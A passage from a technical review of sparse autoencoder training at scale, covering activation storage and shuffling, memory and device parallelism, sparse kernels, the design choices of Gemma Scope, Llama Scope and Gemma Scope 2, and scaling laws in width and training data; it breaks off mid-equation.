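A trainer can run the subject model once and save its activations, or run it alongside the autoencoder and discard each activation after use. The better choice depends partly on the autoencoder's width. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so reaching the middle of a model with eight billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations. Training an autoencoder on that token with dense operations takes about 0.8 billion operations at 16,384 latents and 6.4 billion at 131,072. For narrow autoencoders, the subject model accounts for most of the computation, and generating activations afresh repeats that computation for every run. An autoencoder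 with 16 million latents needs over 100 billion operations per token even with efficient code, so generating activations adds little to the total.

For Gemma Scope, DeepMind trained many fairly narrow autoencoders on the same sites, and it stored the activations on disk instead of generating them during training. Eight billion activations from one site of Gemma 2 9B, saved as 32-bit numbers, filled about 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes). All sites of the 2B and 9B models together took about 17 pebibytes, and the whole project took about 20 pebibytes (22 million gigabytes). Lieberum and colleagues estimated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. They thought generating activations during training would be better if disk space were limited, the disks were slow, or the researchers already knew the exact settings to use.

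Disk speed matters because each training step is short. Using eight of Google's TPU chips, DeepMind could process a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds with 131,072 latents. At that pace, an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B's residual stream reads about 1.3 gigabytes per second. DeepMind therefore set up shared servers that each read one slice of a site's data and passed the batches to several training jobs at once. If a job fell behind, the servers looped through the data again to supply the batches it had missed. The team accepted that jobs would not all receive the same data in the same order, because this setup was faster.

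Zhuo and colleagues generated activations during training instead. Their cross-layer transcoders need the input and output of the MLP in all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, which makes 72 vectors per token. At two bytes per number, storing these for their 3.2 billion training tokens would have taken about 1.9 petabytes. They kept the activations for only 163,840 tokens in memory at a time, which took about 97 gigabytes.

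Storing activations in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the storage. Llama Scope uses a 16-bit format and cites DeepMind's finding that the two precisions give similar results.

### Shuffling more data than fits in memory

Activations from the same document tend to be highly correlated, so a batch of 4,096 tokens drawn from four 1,024-token passages would give most latents no useful gradient. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) adds that, without shuffling, an autoencoder could learn spurious patterns that depend on the order of the data.

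Anthropic's first datasets fit on one GPU and were trivial to shuffle. For larger ones, its engineers split the shuffle into $K$ jobs, each of which read the entire dataset and wrote $1/K$ of the shuffled result. By the one-layer study in 2023, the dataset had reached 100 terabytes (100 billion vectors of about one kilobyte each), and the reading took days. If each job wrote 100 gigabytes, for example, 1,000 jobs would read 100 petabytes in total.

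The replacement works in several passes. Suppose each job can hold 100 gigabytes and writes 100 files of one gigabyte. For 100 terabytes, the steps are:

1. Each of 1,000 jobs reads a different 100 gigabytes, shuffles it and writes its 100 files. The first files from all the jobs form one group of 1 terabyte, the second files form another, and so on. The groups are already in their final order, but each still needs shuffling inside.
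2. A group is too large for one job, so ten jobs repeat the procedure on it. This divides it into 100 smaller groups of 10 gigabytes.
3. Each small group fits in memory, so one job can shuffle it completely.

Every vector is read three times instead of 1,000. A fourth pass would be enough for 100 petabytes.

Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind shuffled activations within buckets of about a million, which mixes them less thoroughly than a full shuffle. If each passage supplied 1,000 tokens, a bucket would mix 1,000 passages, and a batch of 4,096 would contain about four tokens from each. They suspected that a perfect shuffle would not help much, but did not test this systematically.

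Generating activations during training also limits how well a trainer can mix them, because only the tokens in the buffer are available. Zhuo and colleagues kept at most 512 random tokens from each sequence, so their buffer always held tokens from at least 320 sequences. They discarded the remaining tokens, which meant computing some activations that they never used.

### Reusing a smaller store

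Training on the same activations repeatedly can also reduce storage. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, held the total number of training tokens fixed and varied how many were distinct. Their main experiments used BatchTopK autoencoders with 32 active latents on average, trained on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. For runs of 1.28 billion tokens, the table shows the smallest store they tested that brought explained variance within 0.005 of the best result. Storing activations for 1.28 billion distinct tokens would take 10.5 terabytes.

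| Width | Distinct activations | Passes | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 64 | 0.16 TB |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 32 | 0.33 TB |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 16 | 0.66 TB |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 8 | 1.3 TB |

They summarise the value of repetition with an effective number of activations. If the store holds $U$ activations and training repeats it $R$ times after the first pass, this number is

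$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

The constant $R^*$ sets how quickly repeated activations lose value. Their fit gives about 24 for the narrowest dictionary and 8 for the widest. So 64 passes over 20 million activations are worth about 470 million fresh ones when training the narrowest dictionary, but only about 180 million when training the widest.

The savings are less certain for features that occur very rarely. If a feature appears once in 100 million tokens, a random store of 20 million misses it 82% of the time, and repeating the stored activations cannot add it. Explained variance would hardly fall as a result. An autoencoder with 16,000 latents would probably not devote one to such a feature, but a much wider one might. The required store also roughly doubled with each doubling of width. If that trend continued, 16 million latents would need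 about 20 billion distinct activations, half the number of tokens in OpenAI's GPT-4 run. This extrapolates far beyond the tested widths, and Koriagin and colleagues trained only once at each setting.

### The memory of a 16-million-latent autoencoder

For wide autoencoders, the model itself becomes the larger problem. Consider a hypothetical one with $2^{24}$ latents, about 16.8 million, for activations with 4,096 dimensions. Its encoder and decoder together have

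$$2 \times 2^{24} \times 4{,}096 \approx 137\ \text{billion parameters}$$

The Adam optimiser also keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. With 32-bit numbers, each parameter and its two averages take 12 bytes, for a total of about 1.6 terabytes. That would fill more than 20 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the gradients take another 0.55 terabytes.

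The pre-activations can take even more memory. For the batches of 131,072 tokens that Gao and colleagues used in most of their experiments, this autoencoder would compute 2.2 trillion pre-activations. Holding them all at once in 32-bit precision would take 8.8 terabytes, even though TopK then sets nearly all of them to zero.

### Dividing the work between devices

In data parallelism, every device holds a complete copy of the autoencoder and processes its own part of the batch. The devices then average their gradients to keep the copies identical. The example autoencoder is far too large for each device to hold a copy, and averaging would require exchanging 550 gigabytes of gradients at every step.

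Tensor parallelism divides the matrices instead. Each device holds a share of the latents, with their encoder and decoder vectors, and processes every token. It computes its pre-activations without communicating, then produces a partial reconstruction from its latents. The devices then sum these partial reconstructions. For 131,072 tokens with 4,096 dimensions, the reconstructions occupy 2.1 gigabytes, 256 times less than the gradients.

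Tensor parallelism requires every device to receive the whole batch, and for a narrow autoencoder this transfer can take longer than the computation. Lieberum and colleagues therefore used as much data parallelism as possible at 16,384 latents and as much tensor parallelism as possible at greater widths.

Two other common methods depend on a network having many layers. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different devices, which work on different parts of the batch at the same time. An autoencoder has only an encoder and a decoder, so it could occupy two devices at most. Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) stores every layer's weights split across devices and assembles one complete layer on each device just before using it. This saves memory when each layer is a small part of the model, but in the example one layer is half the model and takes 275 gigabytes. A deep network can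 also fetch the next layer while computing the current one, but a two-layer network has little computation to overlap with the transfer. Gao and colleagues found both methods inapplicable to a network with so few layers and combined data parallelism with tensor parallelism, splitting their largest autoencoder 512 ways.

TopK complicates sharding because the $k$ largest pre-activations for a token can be on any of the devices. In a simple exact method, each device sends its own $k$ largest values to all the others. Every device then finds the $k$-th largest value overall and keeps its own latents that are at least that large. With $k = 32$ and 512 shards, the devices would exchange 16,384 values per token to select 32.

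To reduce this traffic, Gao and colleagues limited each shard to a capacity factor of 2, which usually means that a shard may send twice its average share. With four shards and $k = 32$, for example, each would send 16 values instead of 32. The selection may then be inexact, because a shard that held more than 16 of the true top 32 would lose some of them. This should be rare if strongly active latents are spread evenly across the shards.

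### Sparse kernels, operation by operation

A training step involves six large matrix products. With ordinary dense arithmetic, each takes $Bnd$ multiplications, where $B$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $n$ the number of latents and $d$ the number of dimensions. Only $k$ latents are active for each token, and Gao and colleagues wrote kernels (low-level GPU programs) that skip the resulting zeros in five of the six products.

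| Product | What the efficient version computes | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, forward | All pre-activations, as before | $Bnd$ |
| Decoder, forward | The sum of the active latents' decoder vectors | $Bkd$ |
| Decoder gradient | The error times each active latent's activation | $Bkd$ |
| Latent gradient | The dot product of the error with each active decoder vector | $Bkd$ |
| Encoder gradient | The input times each active latent's gradient | $Bkd$ |
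| Bias gradient through the encoder | The latent gradients summed over the batch, then multiplied by the encoder | $nd$ |

One kernel multiplies a dense matrix by a sparse one, and is used for the decoder's forward pass and the gradients of both weight matrices. Another multiplies two dense matrices but computes only selected entries of the result, and is used for the latent gradient. The encoder subtracts the same decoder bias for every token, so when computing the bias gradient, the trainer can sum over the batch before multiplying by the encoder weights.

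With 16.8 million latents and $k = 32$, $Bkd$ is about 500,000 times smaller than $Bnd$. The five efficient products therefore need almost no compute, but the encoder's forward pass needs as much as before, because the autoencoder has to compute every pre-activation to find the $k$ largest. Total compute falls from six dense products to little more than one, a saving of at most about sixfold. Gao and colleagues suggest combining autoencoders with mixture-of-experts methods, which run only part of a network on each input. This could avoid computing every pre-activation and remove that limit.

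Memory access also limits speed in practice. A GPU reads neighbouring numbers much faster than scattered ones, so Gao and colleagues stored the decoder matrix transposed, with each latent's decoder vector in one contiguous block. They report that a naive implementation could be ten times slower than theirs at the largest scales. The speedup can exceed sixfold because they also improved sharding and memory use.

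Zhuo and colleagues measured some of these effects separately for a cross-layer transcoder on 128 GPUs. Their baseline split the latents across devices in both the encoder and the decoder. The new arrangement split the decoder by output coordinate instead. The devices exchanged only the active latents, and each device used them to compute its own part of the reconstruction.

| Method | Seconds per step | Speedup |
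|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder divided by latent | 1.025 | 1.0× |
| Decoder divided by coordinate, dense arithmetic | 0.552 | 1.9× |
| The same, reading only active decoder vectors | 0.436 | 2.4× |
| The same, with reading and summing in one kernel | 0.355 | 2.9× |

About 70% of the time saved came from rearranging the decoder, before the researchers skipped any multiplications.

### Why large batches matter

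Some of the work in a training step takes the same time for any batch size. Adam updates all 137 billion parameters of the example autoencoder, and data-parallel copies exchange all their gradients, whether the batch has 4,096 tokens or 131,072. Training on 40 billion tokens takes about 9.8 million steps with the smaller batch and 305,000 with the larger one, so the larger batch cuts the total time spent on this work by a factor of 32. Devices also fetch each weight from memory less often, since they use it for more tokens at a time.

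Gao and colleagues found that, with suitable settings, batch size had little effect on the error at convergence. It mattered substantially when they stopped training at the compute-optimal point, before convergence. The 16-million-latent run also ended before convergence, so its result may depend more on batch size.

The memory needed for pre-activations grows in proportion to the batch size, which limits how many tokens fit in one pass. Trainers can process a larger batch in parts and add up the gradients before each update. Zhuo and colleagues processed each batch of 32,768 tokens in four parts.

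### Models that cover many layers

Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder writes to its own layer and every later one, so a subject model with $L$ layers needs $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices. Zhuo and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 36 layers, 4,096 dimensions and 32,768 latents per layer, which has 666 decoder matrices and 36 encoder matrices, or about 94 billion parameters. Thirty-six separate transcoders of the same width would have fewer than 10 billion.

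McDougall and colleagues faced the same growth in Gemma Scope 2. They used a variant of OpenAI's sparse kernels, which made compute grow roughly linearly with the number of layers instead of quadratically. The kernels do not reduce the number of parameters, so the team also split the decoder weights across many devices. They limited data parallelism to avoid exchanging such large gradients.

They also started the multi-layer models from single-layer autoencoders they had already trained, which are faster to train and easier to run in parallel. Simply joining these produced redundant latents, because several layers often represent nearly the same concept. The team therefore worked through the layers in order, and each time it chose a latent, it excluded the most similar latent in each later layer. It began training with a high L0 target, based on the combined L0 of the chosen latents, and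 lowered the target over 50,000 steps. The decoder vectors stayed fairly close to their starting directions, so the single-layer autoencoders had already found much of what the multi-layer model ended up using.

Even with these savings, McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For every model size, they also trained crosscoders, which reconstruct the activations of several layers from a shared set of latents. Each crosscoder covered four layers and so required 10 decoder matrices under the same rule.

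### How the costs favour some activation functions

TopK suits sparse kernels well because every token has the same number of active latents, so the amount of memory to reserve and data to exchange is known in advance. With JumpReLU, the number varies between tokens and can be very high early in training, when sparse arithmetic may be slower than dense. Zhuo and colleagues describe JumpReLU training that monitors L0 and switches to sparse kernels once it has fallen far enough. BatchTopK fixes only the total number of active latents in a batch, and an exact version has to rank pre-activations across all tokens and shards.

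JumpReLU has an advantage when the latents are on different devices, because each latent can compare its pre-activation with its own threshold without communication between devices. ReLU and Gated autoencoders share this advantage. The Gated method's second decoder pass should require little compute with sparse kernels.

Anthropic's pre-activation loss gives a gradient to every latent that is off, so computing it directly would make the encoder gradient dense again. But for a given latent, every token on which it is off contributes its input vector with the same weight. A trainer could therefore sum the inputs over the whole batch once and, for each latent, subtract the inputs on which it fired.

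These differences are manageable, since McDougall and colleagues used sparse kernels with JumpReLU. But if a sparsity penalty gives the wrong L0, retraining doubles the compute, which for a very wide autoencoder probably outweighs the extra communication that TopK needs. Knowing L0 in advance also means fewer runs share the same activations, which weakens the main reason for storing them.

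## What Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Gemma Scope 2 chose

An open suite is a set of autoencoders that one team trains across many layers of a model and publishes for others to use. The team has to divide a fixed amount of compute among coverage, width and training length, which leaves little for comparing training recipes at full size.

For DeepMind's Gemma Scope (August 2024), Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3. Training compute grows with width times tokens, so an autoencoder with a million latents trained on 16 billion tokens takes about 256 times as much compute as one with 16,384 latents trained on 4 billion. That is over three times the compute needed to train one of these narrow autoencoders for each of three sites in all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, 78 in total. The team wanted researchers to be able to trace computations through a whole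 model, so it covered every layer of the 2B and 9B models at moderate widths and trained million-latent autoencoders on only three layers of each.

A largely academic team led from Fudan University released Llama Scope in October 2024. DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. All three suites also include transcoders.

| Choice | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
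| Subject models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; three layers of 27B and of the 9B chat model | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and chat |
| Sites | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream; transcoders on 2B | The same three, and transcoders | The same three, transcoders and multi-layer models |
| Widths | 16,384 to 1 million | 32,768 and 131,072 | 16,000 to 1 million (rounded) |
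| Tokens per autoencoder | 4, 8 or 16 billion | Not reported | Not reported |
| Activation function | JumpReLU | TopK, converted to a threshold | JumpReLU; BatchTopK for training many multi-layer models |
| Sparsity control | L0 penalty at several strengths | k = 50, lowered from 4,096 | Quadratic L0 penalty with targets of 10 to 150; frequency penalty |
| Decoder norm | Fixed at 1 | Free, counted in the selection | Fixed at 1 |
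| Input scaling | Mean squared norm of 1 | Mean norm of √d | Mean squared norm of 1 |
| Against dead latents | Transpose initialisation, penalty warm-up over 10,000 steps | Transpose initialisation, falling k, no auxiliary loss | Transpose initialisation, penalty warm-up over 50,000 steps |
| Adam settings | β = (0, 0.999), learning rate 0.00007 | β = (0.9, 0.999), learning rate 0.0008, falling to zero over the last 20% | As in Gemma Scope |

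### Gemma Scope: one recipe at every site

Lieberum and colleagues say they used JumpReLU throughout because it had a slightly better tradeoff between sparsity and fidelity than the alternatives, and because it lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. The evidence for the better tradeoff comes from DeepMind's July 2024 comparison, which covered only Gemma 2 9B.

After scaling the inputs, Gemma Scope used the same learning rate and threshold window in every run. It varied the penalty coefficient and published several autoencoders of different sparsity for each site and width, over 2,000 in all. One JumpReLU recipe therefore works at three kinds of site, from 16,384 to a million latents. But the suite contains no TopK or Gated autoencoders, so it adds nothing to the earlier comparison of those methods with JumpReLU.

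In Gemma Scope's evaluations, normalised error was roughly the same at all three sites, while delta loss was consistently higher on the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that this is because a single attention or MLP layer contributes only a small part of the stream. Equal normalised errors at two sites can therefore have very different effects on the loss. If an MLP output is a tenth as long as the stream, for example, an error equal to 20% of the output's squared length is only 0.2% of the stream's squared length.

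Llama Scope reports that residual-stream autoencoders generally did best on all its measures, including delta loss. In its plots, however, residual reconstructions raised the loss by roughly 0.1 to 0.5 at the three layers shown in detail, whereas attention reconstructions raised it by about 0.01 or less.

Wider autoencoders in Gemma Scope had a lower delta loss at the same L0. The main test used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with widths from 16,384 to 524,288 and the same penalty coefficients at each width. The narrowest autoencoders trained on half as many tokens as the others, which may explain part of their higher delta loss. Most latents fired less often as width grew, but a cluster of extremely frequent ones remained. Lieberum and colleagues warn that a wide autoencoder may use its extra latents for common combinations of features it already has.

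Reconstruction quality also varied with token position and type of text. In the middle of Gemma 2 9B, the error was close to zero on the first few tokens of a passage and then rose quickly. For attention outputs, it was nearly flat after about 100 tokens. For MLP outputs, it peaked around the tenth token and then declined slightly. Delta loss was lowest on mathematics problems and highest on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings. The team attributes the Europarl result to the autoencoders' mostly English training text.

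### Llama Scope: TopK with a falling k and a final threshold

Llama Scope trained autoencoders of two widths at four sites in each of 32 layers, for a total of 256. It changed TopK in three ways. The first change was to multiply each pre-activation by the norm of its latent's decoder vector before selecting latents. The other two concern the beginning and end of training.

Like Makhzani and Frey, Llama Scope starts with a large $k$ so that every latent gets frequent gradients early in training. It lowers $k$ from 4,096, the dimension of the residual stream, to 50 over the first 10% of training. With 32,768 latents, the average latent is selected on one token in 8 at the start and one in 655 once $k$ reaches 50.

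Llama Scope tested this schedule on one autoencoder, for the residual stream of layer 15. Without the schedule, many latents stayed silent for the first third of training, whereas with it almost all fired at least once in a million tokens throughout. Both runs converged to the same squared error, so the schedule made training faster without improving the result. The schedule also helps explain why Llama Scope could omit an auxiliary loss, although both its widths are far below the millions of latents at which Gao and colleagues saw most latents die.

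After training, He and colleagues replace TopK with a single threshold $\theta$. They choose it so that the average number of active latents stays at $k$:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_i H\big(a_i(x) - \theta\big)\Big] = k$$

Here $H$ is the step function and $a_i$ is the latent's activation after folding the decoder norm into the encoder. This folded activation equals the score that TopK used for ranking, so all latents can share one threshold. As with BatchTopK's threshold, whether a latent is active at inference no longer depends on the other latents' activations. On the residual stream, switching from TopK to the threshold left explained variance almost unchanged at every layer.

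With other settings held constant, switching from ReLU to TopK reduced L0 from around 150 to 50 at three layers while matching or improving both explained variance and delta loss. GPT-4o rated 768 latents for how consistently their strongest examples fit a pattern, and the two methods scored about the same. The ratings did not cover weak activations, where the methods would probably differ most.

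The evidence for norm-aware selection is weak. He and colleagues found that ordinary TopK with unit-length decoder vectors explained at least 5 percentage points less variance, but they suspect a bug in their implementation of it.

Two of their quality checks also need care. They aimed to keep latents that fire on over 10% of tokens below 2% of the total. At $k = 50$ this target is impossible to miss, because the firing rates add up to 50 and fewer than 500 latents can exceed 10%. That is at most 1.5% of 32,768. They also define explained variance as

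$$1 - \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x\rVert_2^2}$$

which compares the error with a guess of zero instead of a guess of the mean. If the mean activation holds 30% of the average squared length, always guessing it scores 0.3. The results cannot be compared directly with Gemma Scope's normalised errors, even before allowing for the different subject models.

### Longer texts and chat models

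Retraining a suite for every use would take a lot of compute, so Gemma Scope and Llama Scope both tested their autoencoders under conditions that differed from training. Llama Scope trained on passages of 1,024 tokens, then ran two middle-layer autoencoders on 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens. On the last 1,024 tokens, the squared error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. L0 could rise only because Llama Scope had switched from TopK to a threshold, since ordinary TopK would have kept exactly 50 latents.

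Llama Scope also applied all 64 of its residual-stream autoencoders to about 4,000 conversations with the chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Only the two at the last layer did noticeably worse than on the base model. One middle-layer autoencoder had a lower delta loss on the chat model (0.090 against 0.162), but the paper cautions that this may only mean the chat task tolerates errors better.

Lieberum and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on the base model with ones trained on the chat model. On 1,024 responses from Gemma 2 9B's chat version, the base-model autoencoders raised the prediction loss only slightly more than the chat-trained ones did, but they compared less favourably on normalised error. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses old features, and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. An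 autoencoder that missed the new features would then have a higher squared error but almost the same delta loss.

The chat-trained autoencoders were a weak standard for comparison, however, because the team trained them on the base suite's documents placed inside the chat format rather than on real conversations. The gap might have been larger with autoencoders trained on conversations.

For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues changed this procedure. They took user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had the Gemma chat models write the responses. They then fine-tuned each base-model autoencoder on the resulting activations. Fine-tuning converges faster than training from scratch and makes it easier to match a chat latent to the base latent it came from. But a chat-specific feature with no counterpart in the base dictionary has to displace an existing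 latent, and a short fine-tune may leave it out. The technical paper does not compare the fine-tuned autoencoders with ones trained from scratch.

### What Gemma Scope 2 kept and changed

Gemma Scope 2 kept most of the 2024 recipe, including the learning rate, batch size, threshold window, unit-length decoder vectors and input scaling. The main changes to the loss were the quadratic L0 penalty, the penalty on latents that fire often, and Matryoshka training.

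The quadratic penalty is useful for a suite because a team can plan the grid of widths and L0 targets in advance. McDougall and colleagues cover every layer of all five models at widths of 16,000 and 256,000 latents and L0 targets of 10 and 100. At four depths they add more widths, as well as L0 targets of 50 and 150. They also repeat one setting per group with different random seeds, so users can check whether a latent of interest reappears.

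The Matryoshka loss and the frequency penalty have conflicting effects. Nested training favours general latents at the front of the dictionary, and in the suite's autoencoders for Gemma 3 1B these latents fired more often than later ones. But no latent in the suite fires on more than 10% of tokens. If the smallest nested group had 128 latents, fewer than 13 of them could be active per token on average. A property present on 30% of tokens could not have a latent of its own, even though nested training is meant to preserve such general properties.

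McDougall and colleagues report no runs that leave out one of the three changes, so the suite shows that the changes work together on models up to 27 billion parameters but not how much each contributes. The case for Matryoshka training still rests on smaller controlled comparisons, such as those of Bussmann and colleagues.

The team did test another addition, a skip connection for transcoders:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,x$$

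The matrix $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ models the linear part of an MLP layer's behaviour, so the latents can specialise in the rest. It adds about 3% to the parameters of a transcoder 16 times as wide as the stream. Skip connections lowered the normalised error at a given L0 for single-layer and cross-layer transcoders. On one prompt, they also reduced the number of latents needed to account for a given share of the influence on the prediction.

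### Short end-to-end fine-tuning

End-to-end training runs the subject model on the reconstructions and penalises changes in its predictions, which squared error measures only indirectly. Every step then needs a forward and backward pass through the rest of the subject model, which would take a lot of compute over a whole training run. McDougall and colleagues therefore train on squared error and then fine-tune a few of the autoencoders end to end, following work by Braun and colleagues and by Karvonen.

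Let $E$ be the squared error and $D$ the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions move when it runs on the reconstruction. The fine-tuning loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{E + \alpha\beta D}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{E}{D + 10^{-8}}$$

The trainer picks $\beta$, and gradient descent treats $\alpha$ as a constant. Ignoring the tiny constant in the denominator, the gradient is

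$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = \frac{E}{1+\beta}\,\big(\nabla \log E + \beta\,\nabla \log D\big)$$

Training therefore responds to relative changes in the two errors. Suppose $E = 0.2$, $D = 0.05$ and $\beta = 1$, so that $\alpha = 4$. With $\alpha$ fixed, reducing either error by 1% lowers the loss by 0.001. With $\beta = 3$, a 1% reduction in the KL divergence lowers the loss as much as a 3% reduction in squared error. McDougall and colleagues scale the loss this way so that the same $\beta$ can be used at layers where the two errors have very different sizes.

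Because $\alpha D$ is almost equal to $E$, the computed loss is always about $E$, whatever $\beta$ is and however much the predictions have changed. A trainer therefore has to track the KL divergence separately to see whether fine-tuning works. The technical paper gives no results from before and after this step, so it doesn't show how much the step helps.

### Multi-layer models and the return of BatchTopK

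Matryoshka training also made it easier to build Gemma Scope 2's multi-layer models from its single-layer ones. McDougall and colleagues could take the first part of each single-layer dictionary because the most general latents are at the front. They skipped near-duplicates in later layers, measuring similarity by the dot product between the earlier latent's decoder vector and the later latent's encoder vector. This rules out the later latent that responds most strongly to the earlier one's output.

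The suite contains only JumpReLU models, but the team typically trained the multi-layer ones with BatchTopK and then converted them. BatchTopK fixes the total number of active latents per batch, which suits sparse kernels on Google's TPU chips, and the team did not find it worthwhile to extend those kernels to JumpReLU training. To convert a model, the team gave each latent its own threshold, based on how often the latent fired in training.

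A suite's label may not show which training method its developers preferred. Where compute was tightest, the lab that introduced JumpReLU trained its autoencoders with another method but kept JumpReLU as the form in which people use them.

### Recipes in use in 2026

TopK appears to be the most common choice in the suites of 2026. On 30 April, Alibaba's Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen, 2026), 14 groups of autoencoders for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Five of the models are dense, with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters (*Qwen AI Releases Qwen-Scope*, 2026), and two are mixture-of-experts models. According to a third-party summary, *Qwen-Scope SAEs Unlock Actionable LLM Internals*, the autoencoders read the residual stream at each layer and use $k = 50$ or $100$. Those for dense models have 16 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions.

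*Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, a smaller suite for a newer model, follows OpenAI's 2024 recipe closely. It has 40,960 latents at each of 64 layers, $k = 50$, unit-length decoder vectors, and AuxK with 512 dead latents and a weight of 1/32. But each autoencoder trained on only 110 million tokens of code, less than 3% of Gemma Scope's minimum. A latent that fires once in a million tokens would have fired only about 110 times during training. The suite's developers also kept checkpoints from 50 million tokens, because these reconstruct the model's "thinking" text better than the final versions do.

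Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, applied TopK to diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in the tokens over several steps. They trained 16,000-latent autoencoders at six layers of two such models and of two ordinary language models. At some early layers, inserting an autoencoder lowered the diffusion models' prediction loss, an effect that was weak or absent in the ordinary models. Delta loss is negative in these cases even though a reconstruction can't be better than perfect, so for diffusion models it needs to be read alongside squared error. Their stated objective also includes an L1 penalty, although their autoencoders use TopK, and this penalty would bring back some shrinkage if its coefficient were above zero.

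Some researchers choose TopK largely by precedent. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), which traces how a model represents singular and plural, describes TopK as the method OpenAI's researchers prefer. That is a sensible basis for choosing a tool for a study of grammar, but it makes the number of papers using a recipe weak evidence of its quality. Researchers also regularly use BatchTopK, for example in *MetaSAEs* and in Koriagin and colleagues' work on repeated training data.

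Autoencoders with ReLU and an L1 penalty are now used mainly for comparison. Bhalla and colleagues, Delisle and Tan, and *SynthSAEBench* all trained them in 2026 alongside newer kinds. Jedryszek and Crook are an exception, since they try to improve the ReLU autoencoder itself through weight regularisation.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) also used JumpReLU, and tested the effect of the training text's language, which the large suites never varied. It trained two sets of autoencoders on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B, each with 2.1 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The sets had the same architecture, activation function, loss and other settings, but one used only English text and the other used many languages. The latents were then used to make the models write in a chosen language. On Gemma, multilingual training gave better results on every measure of translation and summarisation, including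 how often the output was in the right language. The gains on Llama were smaller. The multilingual autoencoders also beat Gemma Scope's at this task, although the two differ in more than their training text. The result is consistent with Gemma Scope's poor score on Europarl.

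## Which problems small models showed and which came with size

Between the one-layer study of 2023 and OpenAI's GPT-4 run of 2024, autoencoders became wider, subject models became larger and training runs used more data. Researchers call all three changes "scale", and any of them could have caused a problem that appeared during that period.

A problem can also be missing from small-model papers for reasons unrelated to size. The researchers may not have looked for it, or they may have trained too briefly to encounter it. Suppose a calculation fails at random, on average once in 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the autoencoder. A run of 20,000 steps has an 18% chance of at least one failure, while a run of 305,000 steps (40 billion tokens in batches of 131,072) has a 95% chance. The failure would look like a result of scale even though it depends only on the number of steps.

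### Width and training length

In April 2024 Anthropic described a scaling study on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer. Its researchers varied the width and the number of steps, held the other settings fixed and tracked the total loss at $\lambda = 5$. Templeton and colleagues used the same kind of study to plan their runs on Claude 3 Sonnet. Like the loss, the best width $n$ and the best number of steps $T$ roughly followed power laws in compute $C$:

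$$n \propto C^{a}, \qquad T \propto C^{b}, \qquad a + b = 1$$

The exponents add up to 1 because compute is proportional to width times steps. Width grew somewhat faster than the number of steps, so $a$ is above one half. If $a$ were 0.55, for example, 100 times the compute would be enough to train 12.6 times as many latents for 7.9 times as many steps.

The best learning rate also fell as a power law in compute, and Templeton and colleagues extrapolated this to their larger runs. They warned that the best balance between width and training steps might change at higher compute budgets. Anthropic found similar trends when it weighted the two loss terms differently, but expected the details to depend on the subject model and layer.

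Under these laws, the best allocation gives each latent less data as the budget grows, so it is hard to attribute a fault in the widest autoencoder to width alone. In autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, about 2% of latents were dead at a width of one million, 35% at four million and 65% at 34 million, but the amount of training per latent may also have differed.

Koriagin and colleagues separated the effects of width and training length more clearly, in 96 runs on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the highest explained variance at their narrowest and widest settings.

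| Total training tokens | 16,000 latents | 128,000 latents | Gain from width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 0.639 | 0.673 | 0.034 |
| 640 million | 0.652 | 0.711 | 0.059 |
| 1.28 billion | 0.653 | 0.720 | 0.067 |

With the smallest budget, an eightfold increase in width seems to help only half as much as with the largest. The wide autoencoder was undertrained at the smallest budget, so someone who had run only the experiment in the first row would have underestimated how much width can help.

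Their fitted law doesn't fully capture this. With the width $D$ in thousands and the effective number of activations $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ in millions, it is

$$\mathrm{EV} = 0.760 - 0.328\,D^{-0.486} - 0.440\,N_{\mathrm{eff}}^{-0.477}$$

The law has separate terms for width and data, so when every activation is fresh it predicts the same gain from width, about 0.054, at every budget. The measured gain doubles across budgets, and this mismatch probably explains why the law fits worst at the smallest budget and at the extreme widths of the largest one. A law fitted to the three narrower dictionaries predicted the widest one well only at 1.28 billion tokens.

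### The joint law in width and k

Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-4 until the error stopped falling, then fitted one law to the normalised error for every width $n$ and number of active latents $k$. It can be written as

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017 + 0.042\ln k)} + e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

The first term shrinks as the autoencoder gets wider. The second is a floor that depends only on $k$. At $k = 32$ the law becomes

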